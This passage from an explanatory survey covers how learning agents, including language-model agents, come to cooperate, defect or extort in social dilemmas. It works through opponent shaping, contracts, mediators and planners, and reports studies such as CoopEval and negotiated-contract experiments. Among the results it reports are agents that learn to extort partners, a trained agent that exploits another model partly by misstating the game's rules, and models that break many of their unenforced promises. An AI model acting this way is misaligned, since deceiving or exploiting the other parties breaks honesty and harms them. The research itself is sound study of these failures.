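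Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose both agents always cooperate, except that agent 2 defects in every third round. Agent 1 then averages 4/3 and agent 2 averages 7/3. If both respond to any other departure by defecting forever, agent 1 does best to accept this arrangement as long as γ is above about 0.83. Constant defection by both agents also remains an equilibrium at every value of γ, because cooperating with a partner that always defects loses 1 per round.

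Repetition therefore turns the dilemma into an equilibrium selection problem. The table shows total expected payoffs at γ = 0.9 for agents that choose between grim trigger and constant defection.

| | Agent 2 plays grim trigger | Agent 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays grim trigger | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| Agent 1 always defects | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

The choice between grim trigger and constant defection is a stag hunt. If agent 1 believes that its partner plays grim trigger with probability p, its expected payoff is 9 + 11p from grim trigger and 10 + 2p from constant defection, so grim trigger is better when p is above 1/9. At γ = 1/2, agent 1 would have to be certain that its partner plays grim trigger for the two strategies even to be equal. A designer who controls both agents can give them a reciprocal strategy, but agents that train separately have to learn one.

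### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

An agent's average payoff in one round is 1 − a + 2b, where a and b are the probabilities that the agent and its partner cooperate. Cooperating thus costs the agent 1 now, and each unit of extra cooperation it brings about in the next round is worth 2γ. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and q after it has defected. Cooperating then pays only if

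2γ(p − q) > 1

At γ = 0.9, the gap between p and q has to exceed 0.56. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, but a partner that has only begun to learn acts roughly at random. If p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is large enough only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the agent learns to defect. Its partner, in the same position, learns to cooperate less after every outcome, which shrinks the gap further. Little cooperation remains by the time either agent might discover the value of retaliating.

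Gradient learning accounts for how the partner reacts under its current policy, but not for how the agent's behaviour affects what the partner learns next. Opponent shaping accounts for this effect too. By convention, "opponent" means any other agent, including one the learner could cooperate with.

### Differentiating through the other agent's next step

The method that started this line of research is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they expect. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the slope with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ for the slope with respect to θ₂. An ordinary learner takes this step:

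θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

A LOLA agent takes this one:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for agent 2. The extra term comes from assuming that agent 2 is an ordinary learner, which will next change θ₂ by η∇₂V₂. Agent 1 tries to increase the reward it will get after that change, approximately V₁ + η(∇₂V₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

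In a single prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is zero, because agent 2's slope towards cooperation is −1 whatever agent 1 does. Repetition changes this. In a simplified example, agent 2 cooperates with the same probability b in every round, while agent 1 cooperates with probability q after a defection and q + s after cooperation. The number s measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. Over a long game the average payoffs are

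V₁ = 1 − (q + sb) + 2b

V₂ = 1 − b + 2(q + sb)

Agent 2 learns to cooperate more when −1 + 2s is positive, so agent 1 benefits if s is above 1/2. But if agent 1 is an ordinary learner, it reduces s, because the slope of V₁ with respect to s is −b. LOLA adds 2η(2 − s) to this slope. With η = 0.5, s approaches 1 and q, which gets no such addition, falls to 0, so agent 1 ends up playing tit-for-tat.

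If η = 0.4, s settles at 0.75 instead. Agent 2 still always cooperates, but agent 1 cooperates in only three rounds out of four, so agent 1 earns 2.25 and agent 2 earns 1.5. Extortion means rewarding a partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more than an equal share of the gains. The same rule can therefore produce fair or unfair cooperation, depending on an assumption about the partner's learning speed.

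Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the full repeated dilemma, where a policy sets the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With 3 added to each payoff to match the game above, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round over 50 training runs, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.02. By the researchers' measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and ordinary learners 20.8%, although the ordinary learners' rewards were almost exactly those of constant defection.

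Foerster and colleagues also paired the two learning rules, with these results on the same scale.

| | Agent 2 learns ordinarily | Agent 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 learns ordinarily | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| Agent 1 uses LOLA | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Each agent does better with LOLA whichever rule the other uses, so self-interested designers would both adopt it. A more elaborate agent that correctly assumed its partner was using LOLA earned 1.83, less than the 1.96 it would have earned by using LOLA itself. These comparisons cover one game, and the LOLA agents knew their partners' parameters and payoffs exactly.

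LOLA agents cooperate less when they can't access each other's parameters. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour did so about 60% of the time.

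### Learning about learning from experience

A shaper doesn't need its partner's parameters if it sees enough of the partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train a shaper on a long series of games. The partner, an ordinary learner, updates its policy between games, while the shaper remembers the whole series and updates only at the end, to increase its total reward. The partner's learning is therefore part of the shaper's environment, and a form of standard reinforcement learning can train the shaper.

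Giving each action the right credit is difficult. Ordinary learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, a single action has about a hundredth of the influence on the update, but the update affects all 100 games that follow. The new method therefore credits each action with later rewards from all the parallel games. An earlier method, M-FOS, gave too much weight to the current game, and agents it trained with the same neural network ended up defecting.

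The shapers learned to extort ordinary learners. When two extorting shapers then trained against each other, each had an incentive to reward the other's cooperation, and both became cooperative. But shapers that trained only with other shapers from the start couldn't escape mutual defection, because none of them, while its own policy was fixed, could observe a partner learning between games. Cooperation emerged reliably only in mixed groups, where ordinary learners gave the shapers a reason to stop defecting and other shapers gave them a reason to stop extorting.

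Meulemans and colleagues found a similar balance inside LOLA. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it models still resembles another LOLA agent, which leads to cooperation. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead in effect optimizes against an ordinary learner, so it learns to extort, and two such agents both do badly when they meet.

They also tested a game called CleanUp-lite, in which two agents harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either agent can leave the cleaning to the other, and can also "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Shapers trained in mixed groups zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods. This is better evidence than the repeated dilemma alone because cooperation here takes many coordinated actions, but the game still has only two players.

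### Adapting within a single game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the division between shapers and ordinary learners. They trained neural networks that read the history of the current game and choose the next move. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents didn't know which kind of partner they had.

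To do well against such varied partners, an agent has to work out what its partner is like during the game and respond. It adapts quickly through its context and slowly through updates to its weights, as described earlier for language models. Adapting through context makes it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze the weights of an agent that adapted this way, a second agent trained against it learned to extort it. Two agents that had both learned extortion then pushed each other towards cooperation.

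In the mixed training, agents learned to cooperate under two reinforcement learning algorithms. They fell back into mutual defection if they trained only against other learning agents, or if the researchers told them who their partner was. The second result is surprising because extra information about a partner usually helps. Here, it meant that agents no longer needed to adapt during the game, so they lost the vulnerability that gave other agents a reason to cooperate.

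The newest method searches for the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. In use, the network uses only the agent's payoffs and the record of its own matches. Against an ordinary learner in the repeated dilemma, the agent ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds, and its partner in 92.9%. With copies of itself, it cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

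To check that the agent was shaping its partner's learning, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the agent's policy kept changing. Among the four methods that entered all five games of a tournament, the new rule had the highest average score. But it came fifth in the stag hunt and third in the Coin Game, where the learned rule was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

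These results largely resolve the objection that opponent shaping requires knowledge of how other agents learn, but only for use after training. During training, the shapers still need partners that learn or adapt like the agents they will meet later. Nobody has shown that they would cope with a very different kind of learner.

### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that the habits language models get from human text don't protect them from learning to defect. Under standard reinforcement learning, models from several families became greedy in all three games tested. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents exchange messages about how much each values some coins and then say how many they want. Trained agents reported their values honestly and then asked for all the coins.

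LOLA is too expensive for models of this size, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which changes one quantity in the usual update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. For agent 1 at time t, the method replaces the advantage A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] A₂(t)

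where the sum runs over all earlier times k and β sets the strength of the new term. If agent 1 has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and the update strengthens actions that help agent 2. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the update strengthens actions that hurt agent 2. Reciprocity is therefore built into the formula. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, with one such term for each of the other agents.

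Pairs of reciprocal agents trained this way averaged 41.6 in Trust-and-Split, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents and 49.9 for pairs trained to maximise their joint reward. But agents trained for joint reward were easy to exploit. When paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6. The reciprocal agents were exploited much less, earning 26.2 while their greedy partners earned 30.0.

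The researchers then froze the weights of one of these reciprocal agents and trained a new agent against it, purely for the new agent's own reward. The new agent learned to cooperate. Capability alone didn't protect GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly. An agent trained against it in the same way learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules of the game.

The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. Training also requires access to every agent's advantages, which competing companies would have little reason to share.

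### Extortion and unstable shaping

A company that lets its agents keep learning from encounters with other companies' agents gives those other agents a chance to shape what its own agents learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested how harmful this could be with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round game, and the other, the shaper, updated only after five games. The shaper saw the previous round's moves and a running count of earlier outcomes.

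Two ordinary learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other earned 1.00 each. Against the shaper, an ordinary learner earned 0.10 while the shaper earned 3.96. The ordinary learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so it failed the safety requirement described earlier. A monitor that compared its earnings with that minimum would have detected the problem without any information about the shaper.

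The same method helped both agents in the stag hunt. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting alone, and the average reward was 1.30. When one agent in each pair was a shaper, every pair learned to hunt together, and each agent earned 3.96. The result differed from the prisoner's dilemma because of the payoffs. The shaper's best outcome in the stag hunt was also its partner's, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it gained most when its partner lost. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model and two-action games without conversation, so the size of the effect might not carry over to more capable agents.

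Reciprocity limits extortion, as the frozen agent in Trust-and-Split showed. Training against agents that specialise in exploitation is another defence. Lee and colleagues did this and reduced the amount an exploiter could win in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

Two shapers can also harm each other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. The riders push their own pedals forwards with forces x and y, and their costs are

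(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider wants to pedal forwards but is penalized for failing to balance the other's force. Ordinary learners settle where their forces, x and y, sum to 1, and if they push equally hard, each has a loss of 0. A LOLA agent pushes harder because it predicts that the other will push less in response. When both do this with a step size of 0.1, the total force settles at 4/3 and each has a loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues prove that whenever two LOLA agents converge in this game, both end up worse off, whatever the step size.

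Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the extra term near points where ordinary learning would stop, and also when the term conflicts with a more cautious rule that anticipates the other agent's next step without trying to influence it. Agents that start near a stable resting point then converge to it if their steps are small enough. In the repeated dilemma, agents using this method still learn tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA agents do.

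The failure seemed likely to come from LOLA's false assumption that its partner is an ordinary learner. An agent could instead assume that its partner uses LOLA, or that its partner assumes the same about it, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed in *COLA* that this sequence can diverge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, a measure of the agents' errors in predicting each other grew from 128 for ordinary LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth level.

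Willi and colleagues then trained a neural network to find a pair of learning rules that anticipate each other correctly. These rules converged over a wider range of step sizes and earned nearly the best total payoff in the repeated dilemma. But the researchers proved that even correct mutual anticipation doesn't always keep agents at a stable resting point, so the false assumption can't be the whole explanation.

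A similar clash occurred in the 2026 tournament. In the game of chicken, M-FOS and another shaping method had learned to drive straight and wait for the other driver to swerve. The rule that Lee and colleagues discovered didn't yield to them either, so these pairs mostly crashed. A shaper trained only on partners that give way may be a bad partner for another shaper.

### Agents that model each other completely

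More capable agents might predict each other in detail instead of assuming a simple learning rule. Each would then have to predict an agent that is predicting it. Game theorists have studied this problem for Bayesian agents, which give each hypothesis a starting probability and revise it as evidence arrives. Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives a starting probability above zero to the true description of its surroundings, including the other agents. This condition is called a grain of truth. The result holds even if the other agents keep learning, because a hypothesis can describe how they learn.

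The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent considers only partners that react only to the previous round, while its own behaviour depends on everything it has seen. If two such agents meet, each has ruled out the other. Considering every computer program doesn't help, because no computer can run the ideal Bayesian learner over all programs, so that learner isn't among the programs it considers.

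A reflective oracle avoids this problem in theory. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the oracle. A program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases, much as players in matching pennies choose at random in the game's only equilibrium. An ideal learner that uses the oracle is itself one of the programs that can use it, so two such learners can include each other among their hypotheses.

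Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of multi-agent learning on this idea. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they model, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, and therefore cooperates.

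This takes one side in the dispute mentioned earlier about cooperating with a near-copy. It follows evidential decision theory, in which agents judge an action by what it indicates about the world, rather than causal decision theory, in which they judge it only by what it causes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue that similarity between agents, such as running the same base model, is a real feature of the world and that an accurate predictor should use it.

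In this framework, agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition provably come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the world, itself and the others. With reflective oracles, one can construct agents that satisfy the condition while considering every computable universe. These agents give simpler universes a higher starting probability. A universe that contains similar agents takes less information to describe, so the agents expect some similarity between themselves and others from the start.

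None of this guarantees a good outcome. In a subjective equilibrium, agents can hold wrong beliefs about actions they never try, so an agent that wrongly expects retaliation may never discover its mistake. A computer also couldn't run the construction exactly, because neither the starting probabilities nor a reflective oracle is computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the answers of some reflective oracle, but it has no general way to tell when they have settled.

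One of the two algorithms that Weis and colleagues tested is a practical method loosely related to this approach. It trains a network to predict its own actions, observations and rewards, and uses those predictions to choose better actions. Its success in the repeated dilemma is encouraging, but they tested small networks in a game with two actions, so the result is weak evidence about highly capable agents that model each other.

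### Similar agents that defect together

Similarity doesn't reliably lead to cooperation in practice. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma met repeatedly, could make agreements, and reasoned alike, which seems to be what the theory above calls for. Yet they all defected at once, which sharply reduced their total rewards.

Anthropic attributes the failure to conformity, but its one-sentence account of the game doesn't rule out other explanations. The agents' similarity explains why they defected at the same time better than why they defected at all. If they knew when the game would end, each could have worked out that it had nothing to lose by defecting near the end, and similar agents would have done so in the same round. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, but their models were much smaller and may have been less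 likely to reason backwards from the last round.

A designer could tell these explanations apart by hiding the length of the game and mixing different models. If the agents stop defecting when they no longer know which round is last, the remedy is to keep the ending uncertain. If they still defect together but mixed groups don't, similarity is the more likely cause. But mixing models might not raise rewards, because even a single early defector can end cooperation if its partners punish defection permanently.

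## Changing the incentives with contracts, mediators and payments

Repetition can sustain cooperation only if agents are likely to meet again and can see what their partners have done. When either condition fails, a designer may have to change the game so that agents no longer gain by defecting. A contract can move payoffs from one agent to another, a mediator can act for agents that delegate to it, and an outside planner can add rewards or penalties.

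### Contracts

Suppose two agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays its partner an amount t.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Agent 1 defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if t is above 1. When both agents cooperate, neither pays anything.

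The contract takes effect only if both agents sign. An agent that expects its partner to sign should sign too, because they then earn 2 each instead of 1. If the partner refuses, signing makes no difference, so both refusing is also an equilibrium. Requiring consent matters because, according to *CoopEval*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed that agents don't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can commit to payments without the other's agreement.

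Contracts can also produce payoffs that no combination of the agents' actions could produce alone. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 by not helping agent 2 and 0 by helping, while agent 2 gains 10 from the help. If agent 2 promises 5 in return, agent 1 helps and both end up with 5. Without the contract, agent 1 could earn at most 1. This works only if the agents have something they can transfer, such as money or computing time.

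The designer has to know the payoffs well enough to choose t. If a lone defector really earned 3.8 instead of 3, a payment of 1.5 would leave it with 2.3, and it would still defect against a cooperator. A much higher t guards against this mistake but makes errors in the record of who did what more expensive.

Suppose the record of each action is wrong with probability e. A cooperator then appears to have defected with probability e, and a defector with probability 1 − e. Cooperating improves an agent's expected balance of payments by (1 − 2e)t and costs it 1 in the underlying game, so it pays only if

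t > 1/(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the records are wrong, the payment t must exceed 1.25, and if 25% are wrong, it must exceed 2. If the records are no better than coin tosses, no payment is large enough. At a 10% error rate, even when two agents always cooperate, one pays the other by mistake in 18% of rounds, although these payments even out over time.

Enforcement adds a similar condition. If the records are accurate but the payment goes through only with probability f, ft must exceed 1. A contract with t = 1.5 therefore fails unless the payment goes through more than two thirds of the time.

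### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In this example, it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
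| Agent 1 defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent 1 always earns more by delegating than by cooperating independently. Delegating earns the same as defecting independently unless agent 2 also delegates, when it earns 2 instead of 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than either alternative. Both agents defecting independently is still an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone gains nothing.

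If the mediator cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, as it does when both agents delegate, an agent could earn 3 by defecting while its partner delegated, and both delegating would no longer be an equilibrium.

A mediator needs no payments, so it suits agents that can't transfer anything to each other. But it must control the actions of the agents that delegate to it. A delivery company that lets a mediator route its vans has to send them along those routes, and the other companies need some way to check that it does. Navigation apps work in a similar way when drivers let a central system choose their routes.

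Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators in game theory, and later researchers, including Ivanov and colleagues (2023), combined mediators with reinforcement learning. *CoopEval* was the first study to offer them to language models.

### Taxes, subsidies and planners that learn

An outside planner can tax every defection or subsidise every act of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tax or subsidy above 1 makes cooperation the better choice. With a subsidy of 1.5, the planner pays 3 every round that both agents cooperate, whereas a tax costs nobody anything once defection has stopped.

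A planner that doesn't know the right amount can learn it, but ordinary trial and error works poorly, because its payments affect welfare only by changing what the agents learn. Baumann therefore has the planner look one learning step ahead, much as a LOLA agent does. The planner updates its parameters θₚ as follows:

θₚ ← θₚ + δ Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢPᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢW

Here W is the welfare from the original game, Pᵢ is what agent i expects to receive from the planner, and ηᵢ is agent i's step size. The term ∇ᵢW measures how changing agent i's policy would affect welfare, and ∇ₚ∇ᵢPᵢ measures how the planner can change the direction in which agent i learns.

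In the prisoner's dilemma used here, welfare is 2 + a + b, where a and b are the agents' probabilities of cooperating. Each agent follows a slope of −1 without a subsidy and s − 1 with a subsidy of s. If both agents use a step size η, one learning step changes welfare by 2η(s − 1). This change increases with s, so the planner raises the subsidy, and once s passes 1, both agents begin learning to cooperate. Without a limit or a charge for spending, the planner would keep raising the subsidy.

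Baumann tested this rule with a cap on payments and a small cost for making them. In his prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. Punishment then cost less because there were few defections left to punish. The table shows how often both agents cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the results after Baumann switched the planner off and let the agents learn for the same length of time again.

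| | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the agents need only temporary help to reach it. In the other two games, the incentives have to stay in place. A planner that could only redistribute rewards between the agents still achieved 91.4% mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but less than 70% in the stag hunt.

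This planner needs the agents' parameters, or estimates of them based on the agents' behaviour, and assumes that the agents learn by following gradients. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider a planner that doesn't know how the agents learn but has a list of possible learning rules and a simulator for each. It gets only one attempt with the real agents, because it can't make them forget what they have learned.

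The planner first searches for a strategy that performs well on average across the simulators, counting both the final outcome and the total paid. The strategy bases each payment on everything the agents have done so far, so their early responses help the planner work out which rule they follow. Huang and colleagues prove that no other strategy is at least as good on both cost and outcome under every rule on the list and better under at least one.

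One example is a stag hunt in which hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts with a probability above 2/3, so two agents that start below that level learn not to hunt. Well-chosen payments can move them above that threshold.

The method assumes that the planner knows the game completely and that the true learning rule is on its list. It also assumes that the agents' next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards offered. A language-model agent that keeps notes on past payments may violate that assumption, because it could learn to hold out for larger payments.

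A planner can also learn from experience, without any model of how the agents learn. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used two nested loops. In the inner loop, participants with random starting policies learned while the planner's policy stayed fixed. In the outer loop, the planner changed its policy to improve its total return over the participants' whole learning process.

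Balaguer and colleagues tested their trained planner in a game where four participants with unequal budgets could contribute to a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the planner decided how to divide it. If it divided the fund equally, a participant would get back only 0.4 of every unit contributed, so keeping the money would be better. Welfare was higher under the trained planner than under four standard rules, both with artificial learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. One of those rules shares the fund in proportion to contributions, which already makes contributing worthwhile, so the planner's advantage over it probably came from raising contributions faster. The human results are less certain because many people dropped out and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses.

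In the same paper, they also applied the method to two-player games in which the "planner" was one of the players and sought only its own return. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned significantly more than tit-for-tat, LOLA or any other strategy they compared. A method for influencing how others learn serves whatever aim its designer chooses. Even a planner that maximises total welfare takes no account of how that welfare is divided among the agents, or of anyone whose payoffs aren't included in the total.

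### How language models use the mechanisms

*CoopEval* is the first study to compare several mechanisms using the same language models. It covers four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Another is the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.

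In the public goods game, three agents can each contribute 1 to a fund that grows by half and is then split equally, so each contributor gets back only 0.5 of the 1 it puts in. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with a second agent, which decides whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can take all 20. If neither cooperates, each earns 4.

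The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points and ran each combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds, and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. Under reputation, it got a new partner every round. In one version it saw that partner's recent record, and in another it also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

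For the other two mechanisms, the agents designed the rules themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator, by listing the action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating agents, or a contract, by listing a payment for each action. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent decided whether to accept the winning proposal, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract. A contract took effect only if every agent signed.

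The table shows the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative choice adds exactly 1 to the pair's total payoff, so the cooperation rates can be calculated from the average payoffs. The scores cover all four dilemmas. A score is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Score in all four | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
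| Repetition | 77% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer records | 36% | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 84% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Contracts and mediators helped most. In theory, every mechanism in the study except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation among agents that are rational at every step. The differences among those mechanisms therefore reflect how well the models used them.

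Most proposals were good. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough because the vote tended to select it. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator had won, which explains why contracts did better than mediators at first.

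Some contracts redistributed payoffs as well as encouraging cooperation, so total welfare can rise while one party loses. The Gemini model without reasoning scored 1.14 across the four dilemmas, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

The selection simulation started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than average. This resembles a market where users switch to the model that has served them best. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's payoffs. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it favoured models that used the mechanism well, and cooperation became nearly universal. This is evidence that existing defectors don't outcompete cooperators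 under these mechanisms. It doesn't rule out a new agent that learns to exploit them, because the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models.

The models cooperated much less when partners varied. Longer records reduced cooperation further, perhaps because the models handle long histories poorly. In theory, longer records should help, because without them an agent that defected to punish a defector looks like a defector itself. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the version with short records, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though making future rounds more likely should strengthen the threat of a bad reputation.

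The ranking was different in a stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Agents averaged 3.67 out of a possible 5 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with short records of their partners' behaviour. Contracts barely helped GPT-4o and Qwen. When agents lack only confidence in their partners, there is no real temptation for a contract to remove, and the contract adds complexity.

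### Contracts that agents negotiate

Agents in CoopEval knew every payoff, and the software recorded their actions and collected payments without error. Earlier contracts for reinforcement learning agents were also simple. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which agents bargained over only one number in a fixed-form contract, and an extension to the computer game Minecraft that still only adjusted rewards. The contracts in one of these studies (Haupt and colleagues, 2024) can rule out wasteful equilibria, but CoopEval notes that they may divide the gains very unequally.

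Wyse and colleagues let language models negotiate terms in conversation. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One agent's starting chips are almost all red, and the other's are almost all blue. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left.

The agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, they broke 32% of them on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. A reputation for keeping promises may not solve this problem, because owners can create and shut down AI agents at will.

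Wyse and colleagues therefore added three kinds of binding contract. In the first, another language model, acting as a judge, turned the agreed terms into code listing who would pay for which squares. Once both agents accepted the list, the software carried it out, and an agent that couldn't pay lost all its points. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. In the third, the agents negotiated over points instead of squares, and each could promise the other up to 20 of the points it would earn by reaching the goal.

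On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that listed squares in code and 46% with one in ordinary language. The judge was highly accurate, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Neither kind usually covered every square the agents needed, so they still had to trade. But agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed about half as many further trades, and often said they had no need to trade because they had a contract. Clear terms seem to have helped partly by showing agents what the contract left out.

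On other boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. The contract that listed squares in code raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68% and had no significant effect on the stronger one's. A company whose agent is in the stronger position would have little reason to sign such a contract, although the models accepted contracts 86% of the time overall. Contracts over points were often very unequal on these boards, and in 39% of cases only one agent could receive any points. Most of the results come from one game per board, always between two copies of the same model.

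Negotiation also makes it harder to learn the true payoffs. An agent willing to give ten oranges for one apple has a reason to claim that it would give only five. If a designer uses agents' reports to set payments, the agents have the same reason to misstate what they want.

### Commitments in simulated financial systems

In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and the withdrawals can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. The problem is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, since leaving money in the bank is a good choice if enough others do the same. A binding commitment to leave money in the bank can help by showing other customers that some of it will stay.

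Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested such commitments with seven language models. In one simulation, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount, so every early withdrawal weakens it. In a second simulation, eight lenders decide whether to extend loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In a third, a project launches only if it attracts 14 of 15 possible pledges.

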